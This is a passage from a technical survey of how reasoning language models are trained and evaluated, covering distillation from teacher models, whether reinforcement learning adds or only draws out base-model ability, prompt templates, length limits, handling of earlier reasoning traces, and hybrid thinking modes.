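Longer responses bring a different problem, because the teacher scores each step given any mistakes already in the response. If a student has written a running total of 27 instead of 28 and next adds 13, the teacher may well give 40 a high probability, since 40 follows correctly from the mistake. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and its predictions became less confident. Distillation worked better with a response limit of 9,000 tokens than with 3,000, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

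When the teacher spreads its probability evenly, log π_T is nearly the same for every token and no longer separates good steps from bad ones. The remaining term, −log π_S, is largest for the student's rarest tokens, which suggests that training would make its text more random, although Liu and colleagues write that the remaining signal reinforces the student's habits. They add a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident, which raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.6 points. The useful length of the student's reasoning probably depends on how closely the two models match, since NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3 Ultra with a limit of 192,000 tokens.

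A stronger teacher can also produce worse results. In *MOPD*, replacing a math teacher derived from the student with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with different habits, lowered scores on two benchmarks from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6. When the student had to match the teacher's most likely tokens instead of receiving a score for the token it sampled, training collapsed and both scores fell below 1.

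Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, offer a mathematical reason why one bad teacher can do so much damage. If a student minimises its average divergence from several teachers pᵢ with weights wᵢ, the ideal result for a response y is

- Forward KL: π(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y)
- Reverse KL: π(y) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(y)^wᵢ

If an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, and the second teacher spreads its probability evenly over ten responses, reverse KL keeps the correct one at 98% and forward KL at 90%. If the same expert is combined with a second teacher that gives the correct one of only two responses a probability of 10⁻³⁰, forward KL still leaves it at 89%, but reverse KL cuts it to 6%. Ratios that extreme can build up over a long response, because thirty tokens that are each ten times too likely by a teacher's estimate give a combined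 ratio of 10³⁰.

Routing each prompt to a single teacher avoids this averaging within a prompt, but all the updates still change the same weights, so training on one field can damage another. Lin and colleagues therefore have every teacher score every response. Where the teachers agree on whether a token should become more probable, the student learns from all of them. Where they disagree, it learns from the teacher for the prompt's field, unless the other teachers' scores strongly oppose that teacher's, in which case the token gets no reward. This method beat ordinary routing on math and programming benchmarks.

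## Whether fine-tuning adds ability or draws out what the base model has

A student model can learn from its teacher's text or scores, but reinforcement learning on checked answers can only reinforce traces that the model has written itself. Researchers therefore disagree about what it achieves. The elicitation view, also known as sharpening, is that a trained model solves only problems that its base model would also solve in a feasible number of attempts, and that training just makes success more frequent. Others hold that training can also produce solutions that the base model would practically never write.

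Both claims need a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would write any proof.

### Counting problems solved at least once

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

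pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ would give 0.67, and on average this shortcut gives too low a value.

Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 2% of the time.

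| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 35 | 50% | 51% |
| 256 | 50% | 99% |

A is much better for someone who asks only once, but only B can solve the other half of the problems. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, it should raise the score at one attempt and either lower the score at many attempts or leave it unchanged.

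### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six sets of math problems, and ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

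The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers are good evidence that the training added little coverage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning always reduces it. In the main comparison, all six algorithms scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. The clear loss on Omni-MATH came with longer training. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so repetition may have contributed to the loss.

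Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's traces stayed above its base model at every k.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) examined the traces behind such curves. They sampled 256 answers per problem from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped traces that shared most of their text. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct correct traces and greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong ones. SFT on a stronger model's traces added distinct correct traces but kept the wrong ones. This helps explain why developers run SFT before reinforcement learning. The measure compares strings of characters, though, so it can count two wordings of one method as distinct traces.

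### Lucky answers and longer training

At large k, a model can get credit for guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read some of the traces. They found at least one correct trace for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. But their standard was lenient in at least one case. One response they present as correct is a base-model solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The trace adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1924 instead of 2024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is right and the two errors cancel, so the trace still reaches the correct answer, 73.

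*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the Pass@K formula but counts only samples with both a correct answer and a sound trace. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each trace several times. By this measure, the DAPO model stayed ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

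This reply is strongest where guessing is easy. Base models also caught up in Yue and colleagues' programming results, and guessing does not explain that, since a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO should favor sound traces under certain assumptions. Suppose sound traces lead to the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with a lower probability β. If a share p of the model's traces are sound and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

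- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound trace
- −p(α − β)/σ for an unsound trace

With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.2, the expected advantages are +0.97 for sound traces and −0.24 for unsound ones. But the proof treats all unsound traces as one group. A kind of unsound trace that succeeds more often than the average trace also gets a positive advantage. This may have happened in the maze experiments described earlier, where accuracy rose while the share of valid traces fell.

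Another reply is that the training runs were too short. ProRL (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, suggests that earlier runs covered too few subjects and ended before the models had begun to explore. It reports that, after prolonged training, its model solved problems that the starting model had failed under extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper also acknowledges a loss in pass@k. Matsutani and colleagues point out that ProRL started from a model distilled from R1. Its results are therefore evidence that long reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of a model that has already learned from a teacher, which is a weaker claim than that it can extend those of a plain base model.

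### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly draws out existing ability, the reward might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several deliberately poor rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
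| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than all the models, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's use of Python code, which it wrote in 65% of its answers although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with any of the poor rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss.

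Rewards assigned by coin toss change the model even though the average advantage of every token is zero. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping in GRPO, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones and can therefore amplify behavior that was already likely.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the Qwen model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* gives the main figures. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found gains from wrong rewards in Qwen3-8B and suggests contamination as a possible cause, though the signs of memorization were weaker. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the prompt format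 probably made the base model's starting score too low, which the next section discusses.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also work on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of pre-training and one saved 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When they trained both on the same rollouts from the later version, with the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one gained 13.7, averaged over 16 runs. Because both versions trained on identical answers, this result also counts against the idea that random rewards help strong models only because strong models write fewer wrong answers.

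Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from questions that are noise, so this training must have drawn on something the base model already had. However, the best runs overstate how well the method works, because picking them out requires knowing the correct answers.

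### Habits already in the base model

Training can make habits such as using code more frequent. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gandhi and colleagues on four other habits: checking results, backtracking from dead ends, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning improved base models that already had these habits, but models that lacked them struggled to benefit from it.

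Studies of the networks' internal activity also provide evidence. The survey cites a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues, who found that base models already contain a direction for backtracking, meaning a pattern of activity that corresponds to this behavior. Venhoff and colleagues argue that base models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and that reasoning models learn when to use them.

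Developers can also train a missing habit into a model before reinforcement learning. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) mentions studies in which researchers prepared base models by continuing pre-training on text that shows checking and backtracking. These models had the habit when reinforcement learning started, but they learned it from the added training.

A model can use a reasoning habit often without benefiting from it. In another study from the survey, reflection during use mostly confirmed the model's first answer. Adding reflective traces to the training data still helped, because it made the first answer more accurate.

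### Models with a known history

Outsiders rarely know what a base model saw in pre-training, so they can't tell whether a behavior that appears after fine-tuning is new. Two studies from July 2026 avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies a 12-layer model that rewrites strings of letters according to rules. One rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another shortens "bc" to "a". In pre-training, the model saw only single steps that followed the rules. It was then trained with GRPO to reduce a long string to one letter, and it received a reward if the last letter was right and the steps were in the proper format. The harder problems needed more single steps than fit within 256 tokens, so to solve them the model had to combine steps, for instance by going directly from "bae"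 to "a".

The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. Its combined steps were mostly valid, although the reward didn't depend on their validity. When fine-tuned on successful rollouts alone, much as in STaR, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also learned to copy the invalid steps in those rollouts.

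Combined steps appeared reliably only if the pre-training data had included several shortenings in a row. In one comparison, the data contained about the same total number of shortenings, but they were scattered, and the effect largely disappeared.

The team got a similar result with Qwen3-4B. They used SFT to teach it to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, then applied GRPO. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts each. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

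These are the strongest results against the view that fine-tuning only draws out existing ability, but both tasks are hard because of the length limit. The starting model's slower method might have worked with more tokens. The experiments show a model learning shortcuts it had almost never used before, rather than learning to solve a problem it had no method for.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, got a more mixed result with chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, then with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on puzzles. In each puzzle, the model plays a move, the environment replies, and the model earns a reward only if all its moves are correct. Yue and colleagues had suggested that such repeated interaction might let reinforcement learning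 go beyond the base model. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models, and more pre-training often raised it further.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought some correct moves that had been rare (below 5% probability) into the model's top three choices, but also strengthened wrong moves. A move with a probability of 4% would almost certainly turn up in 256 samples, so many of these rare moves would count as elicited under Yue and colleagues' definition.

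On longer tasks, sharpening could look like new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time, even though training has only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

### A higher ceiling or a faster climb

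A better score can mean that a training method has a higher ceiling or that it gets to the same ceiling sooner. Li and colleagues, in their primer on reasoning data, warn against confusing the two. Khatri and colleagues (2025) separated them by fitting accuracy to an S-shaped curve. Such a curve can have the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness.

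Suppose two methods start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there from 20% after 1 unit of computation. The second has a ceiling of 80% and gets halfway there after 4 units. After 1 unit, the first leads by 40% to 32%, so someone who ran only a short experiment would choose it. After 16 units, the second leads by 68% to 58%.

This ceiling is the accuracy a model would reach on a single attempt after unlimited training, so it can rise a long way without any gain in coverage. In Yue and colleagues' main comparison of algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

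Pre-training affects both the level and the speed. Most of Shen and colleagues' chess runs ended before the curve flattened, so they fitted a straight line to the early part:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the model's loss after pre-training, N its number of parameters, T its number of pre-training tokens, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of computation. Models with a lower loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster. The same pattern held in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

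A model's current score doesn't always show how much it can improve with training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the study's arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### Where each claim holds

*Where RL Breaks* notes that studies on both sides of this debate find that reinforcement learning combines skills the base model already has. The two sides disagree partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. It should count by the practical test of what a model can solve in a feasible number of attempts.

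Elicitation describes most short runs on competition mathematics well. The base model already solves most of the problems occasionally, the training problems all come from one subject, and the runs last only a few hundred steps. Elicitation also fits the fact that a small dataset is enough for SFT when the base model already has the skill. The gains from random rewards are the purest example of elicitation.

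Models seem to need more preparation to combine skills in new ways. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which reinforcement learning extended a model's range after SFT had taught it the basic skills separately, but generalized poorly after SFT on complete traces. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while another sequence of stages from the same checkpoint only sharpened the model. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the model gained new ability, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that even large samples are an imperfect measure of what a base model could do. The length of training also matters, since combined steps in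 the letter-rewriting task became common only after about 5,000 training iterations.

None of this sets a limit on frontier models. The largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested had about a twentieth as many parameters as R1-Zero, and their GRPO runs were far shorter. Leading developers also alternate reinforcement learning with SFT and distillation, so each round starts from a model that the previous round changed, and the original base model is no longer the relevant bound. When a frontier model solves a problem that earlier models could not, the result alone isn't enough to tell which stage supplied the ability. To find out, its developer would have to sample heavily from the checkpoints saved before each stage.

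## Prompt templates, tags and length limits in training and in use

Fine-tuning changes the probability of a response given one exact sequence of tokens. That sequence contains the problem q, the text a that the template puts before it, and the text b that the template puts after it, so training works on

π(y | a, q, b)

The problem q changes from one training example to the next, while the template text around it, a and b, usually stays the same. The loss doesn't include π(y | a′, q, b′), the model's behaviour on the same problem in a different template. Some of the training carries over to the new template because the same weights produce both distributions, but finding out how much requires a test. In an extreme case, the Sokoban model described earlier solved nothing once the prompt renamed its moves.

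### Three templates

The table shows three templates, with special tokens described in words. Liu and colleagues used the first two in their experiments, and the third comes from a copy of DeepSeek's documentation on Hugging Face.

| Position | Qwen-Math | R1 | DeepSeek-V4, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A marker that opens a turn, the word "system" | "A conversation between User and Assistant." | A marker that begins the text |
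| Instruction | A request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box | Sentences explaining that the assistant thinks first, then answers, with tags around each part | The developer's system prompt |
| Before the problem | Markers that close the system turn and open the user's | The word "User" and a colon | One marker for the user |
| Between the problem and the trace | Markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's | The word "Assistant", a colon, an opening thinking tag | One marker for the assistant, an opening thinking tag |

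The turn markers are single tokens that don't appear in ordinary text, so a model learns their meaning only from examples that include them. The R1 template instead marks the speakers with plain words, which a base model already knows from transcripts. The template ends with the opening thinking tag, so the model's output starts inside a reasoning trace.

### Base models under an unsuitable template

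Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to several base models and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template than without a template. Without a template, Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time.

The template also affected accuracy. The table gives the average scores of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five math benchmarks.

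| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The problem alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model solved more than a third of the problems when given only their text, but almost none with the R1 template. Even Qwen's own template lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team pre-trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would be the prompt closest to their training data.

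They then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning (with Dr. GRPO) under each prompt format except the worked examples. With a suitable set of training problems, all three versions reached about 40%. This was a gain of about 32 points under the R1 template and 7 points with no template, so roughly 25 of the 32 points only restored what the model could already do without the template.

The mismatch also affected which training problems worked best. Narrow problem sets led to lower final scores under the R1 template, but under the Qwen-Math template the best result came from GSM8K, whose school problems are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that a well-matched model needs only to have its correct habits reinforced, while a mismatched one must learn more from the training problems. This evidence comes from one small model.

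Developers can look for a mismatch before training by scoring the untrained model under several templates. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) compares seven templates this way, though its main experiments use only one.

A more detailed prompt is not necessarily better. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained each of two Qwen2.5 base models with a short prompt similar to R1-Zero's and, separately, with a long one that listed strategies, such as verifying steps, and recommended phrases such as "Hmm" and "double check". The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the short prompt, perhaps because it could not follow the long one. The 7-billion-parameter model was about equally accurate with either prompt but wrote shorter responses with the long one.

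### Trained under one template, tested under others

A model that does better with a bare question before training can do better with a template afterward. Yuan and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each trained with a mix of SFT and reinforcement learning, under three unfamiliar templates. The training template was a long instruction to analyse, explore and refine ideas before giving a solution. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with the team's own method, MIFO, in the last row.

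| Training method | Training template | R1-style template | Qwen instruction | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 49.7 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 38.0 |
| ReLIFT | 50.6 | 50.0 | 43.7 | 37.6 |
| SRFT | 54.1 | 50.1 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| MIFO | 54.3 | 51.1 | 45.3 | 41.4 |

The R1-style template, which also asks for reasoning before the answer, lowered scores by at most 4 points, while removing the template lowered them by 12 to 14. Scores fell about as much for Yuan and colleagues' method as for the others, though they call it robust because it came first under every template.

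Without a template, MIFO's score fell from 87.8% to 79.6% on MATH-500 and from 54.8% to 22.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Part of the larger drop on MMLU-Pro may have come from answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, since the bare prompt does not specify one.

### Length limits

The frame also includes a limit on response length, which the prompt doesn't usually mention. During reinforcement learning, traces cut off by the limit normally earn no reward, so training doesn't reinforce them. Chen and colleagues started training Qwen2.5-32B with a limit of 8,000 tokens and gradually raised it to 20,000. The model's early responses averaged about 500 tokens, so the initial limit mostly cut off repetition and gibberish. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 2% to 37%.

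They also tried giving a bonus for longer responses, whether or not the answer was right. Responses grew longer, fewer finished within the limit, and accuracy fell.

Setting the length limit too low in use can hide what a model has learned. Chen and colleagues measured the length of responses from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME. Correct responses averaged 7,634 tokens and wrong ones 19,420. An 8,000-token limit would therefore cut off most of the wrong responses, but probably many of the correct ones too.

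Software can also override the model's decision about when to stop reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with s1, a model they trained on 1,000 examples, and called the method budget forcing. To stop a trace early, the program inserts the marker that ends it. The model then writes an answer, because an answer always followed that marker in its training examples. To prolong a trace, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work.

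Forced continuation raised s1's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. The gains levelled off with repeated use, and the model could fall into loops. Forced stopping and forced continuation also create text unlike the training examples. Stopping can put an answer after an unfinished argument, and continuation extends a trace that the model was about to end.

### Earlier traces in a conversation

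In a longer conversation, the software can either keep earlier traces in the prompt or remove them. Keeping them uses space and computation. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that Qwen3's template searches backwards for the latest message from a real user and deletes all traces before it. Tool results don't count as user messages, so a model that calls several tools in a row keeps its traces until the user writes again.

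The rules differ between models, and newer versions tend to keep more. Most of the table comes from *thinking history*, documentation by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and fine-tunes open models.

| Model | Traces from before the latest user message |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Deleted |
| Qwen 3.6 | Developer chooses |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Developer chooses, kept by default |
| Kimi K2.5 | Deleted |
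| Kimi K2.6 | Developer chooses |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Kept |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | Developer chooses, deleted by default |
| GLM 5.3 | Developer chooses, kept by default |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Deleted |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Kept if the conversation involves tools, otherwise deleted |

*DeepSeek-V4* attributes the last change to a problem with V3.2, which lost its accumulated reasoning and had to reconstruct it when a user sent a follow-up message after a series of tool calls. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its service now returns an error if a request with tools leaves out the earlier reasoning traces. In conversations without tools, the service ignores any earlier traces the developer sends.

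Training data has to follow the same rule. For example, a user asks a question and the model gives answer A1. The user asks another question, and the model calls a tool (A2), reads the result and replies (A3). If the template deletes old traces, Fireworks AI splits this conversation into two training records. The first record trains the model on A1 and its trace. The second removes that trace from the history and trains the model on A2 and A3 with their traces. If the whole conversation were one record, the model would learn to write A2 with the first trace in its context, but that trace would be missing when the model is used.

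A model designed to keep its traces can perform worse when they are deleted. MiniMax (2025) found that many developers were dropping the traces of its M2 model, often because a widely used programming interface had no way to send them back. In the company's own tests, dropping them lowered M2's score from 69.4 to 67.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, and from 87 to 64 on Tau², a test of simulated customer service. Scores on two other benchmarks fell by 6 and 8 points.

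Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, got the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4 Flash. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, deleting every earlier trace raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%, even though DeepSeek's rule is to keep traces when tools are involved. The size of this gain is doubtful because most of it came from the security tasks, while coding barely changed, and deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the average, to 68.0. The team's main method, which deletes only the more predictable parts of traces, gained 11 points on the 80 tasks but only 2 on the full set of 260.

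A smaller test from the same paper helps explain when deleting traces does harm. The team froze agents partway through tasks and changed what was left in the history. The agents scored 0.872 on a set of rules for the next steps with either all traces or only the latest one, and 0.675 with none. But once an agent had written the relevant code to a file, clearing its later reasoning made no difference. A trace seems to matter while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion. This could reconcile the two results, since a web researcher's partial conclusions may appear nowhere else, but neither study tested the other's model or tasks.

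### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

The apparent benefit of fine-tuning depends heavily on the template used in the comparison. The table compares MATH-500 scores for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model with scores for the same model after MIFO training. The scores after training and the base score in the first row come from Yuan and colleagues, and the other base scores come from Liu and colleagues.

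| Template | Base model | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training template | 37.2% | 87.8% | 50.6 |
| Qwen instruction | 50.6% | 77.4% | 26.8 |
| None | 69.0% | 79.6% | 10.6 |

The last two gains are approximate because Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token and stopped at 3,000 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues sampled with some randomness and allowed up to 8,192. These differences are unlikely to explain why the gain shrinks from 51 points to 11.

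The same problem affects the experiments with random rewards in the previous section. Rewards assigned by coin toss brought this base model to 70.8% on MATH-500, only about 2 points above its score with no template. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards may therefore have come from the model learning to cope with the prompt. Correct rewards did clearly better, at 78.5%.

A comparison can be unfair even when both models use the same template, because the template from training favours the trained model. A better test would try several templates on problems outside the test set, pick the best for each model, and also report the scores under a shared template. The test problems, number of attempts and scoring rule should be the same for both models. The scorer should accept correct answers in any readable form. Chen and colleagues' training reward gave zero to a correct answer outside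 a box, and a test with that rule would partly measure formatting.

Sampling settings and length limits need similar care. Matsutani and colleagues used the same temperature (the setting for randomness) and a limit of 16,000 tokens for base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models, and warn that templates and response lengths need meticulous attention. But the same limit can affect models differently. A base model that writes a few hundred tokens has plenty of room, while the distilled model in Chen and colleagues' measurements averaged more than 19,000 tokens on AIME problems it got wrong. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with more room. The limit should be high enough for the model that writes more, and the comparison should report each model's token use next to its accuracy. For agents, it also has to state which earlier traces stayed in the history.

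## Models trained to answer with and without visible thinking

The mode switch is the part of the frame that determines whether a model writes a trace. A hybrid model is a single set of weights trained to answer both with a visible trace (think mode) and without one (no-think mode). Developers want both modes because traces take a lot of compute and many questions don't need them. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens per problem. The model solved 87.5% of the problems in no-think mode and 18.0% in think mode, where 98.6% of its responses hit the limit. Think mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 in no-think mode.

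Developers can also get direct answers from a model that never learned a no-think mode. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes filling the thinking block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so that the model goes straight to its answer. For a given number of tokens, this worked better than cutting real traces short.

### How Qwen3 learned two modes

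The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training for the largest models, after pre-training:

1. SFT on traces for hard problems with checkable answers.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 such problems.
3. Thinking mode fusion, which is SFT on a mixture of responses with and without traces.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the mode switch.

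The Qwen team first trained the model to reason, then added direct answers in the third stage. To preserve its reasoning ability, they had the stage-two model write the reasoning traces for the third stage's training data and kept only the acceptable ones. The direct answers cover a wider range of tasks, such as translation and role-play.

| Part of the example | Think mode | No-think mode |
|---|---|---|
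| Flag in the user's message or system prompt | /think, sometimes left out | /no_think |
| Thinking block | A trace | Empty |
| After the block | The response | The response |

Some think-mode examples have no flag, so the model thinks by default. For longer conversations, the team inserted flags at various points in the user's messages and made each response follow the latest flag. The smaller Qwen3 models skip the four stages and learn both modes from the large models. They are trained first by SFT on responses in each mode, then by on-policy distillation.

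The benefit of a trace depends heavily on the task, as the scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B show.

| Benchmark | Think | No-think |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (many school and university subjects) | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (judged chat responses) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

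### Budgets and effort levels

Qwen3 can also answer from an unfinished trace. The software cuts the trace off at a length the user has set, much as in s1's budget forcing. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this and attributes the ability to mode fusion.

This kind of budget is enforced from outside, and the model isn't told about it in advance. An effort level is given to the model before it starts, so it can write a shorter trace from the beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels, as Liu and Honavar (2026) note in *Thinking Leakage*. Some models don't allow thinking to be turned off completely. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) could turn it off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but could only reduce it to "minimal" in Gemini-3-Flash.

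In open models, a few tokens in the prompt usually control thinking. According to *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a line in Qwen3.8-27B's prompt sets the effort, and Gemma 4 has a flag that turns thinking on. With these models, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower when the prompt asked for thinking and was followed by an empty thought than when thinking was switched off. In Qwen3.5, both methods produce the same prompt.

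A limited amount of thinking can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. *Sanzaru* (2026) reports results from a game in which teams of agents deal with a simulated bomb, with 216 rounds per setting. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of rounds with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with thinking off, capped thinking cut timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

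### Reasoning outside the thinking block

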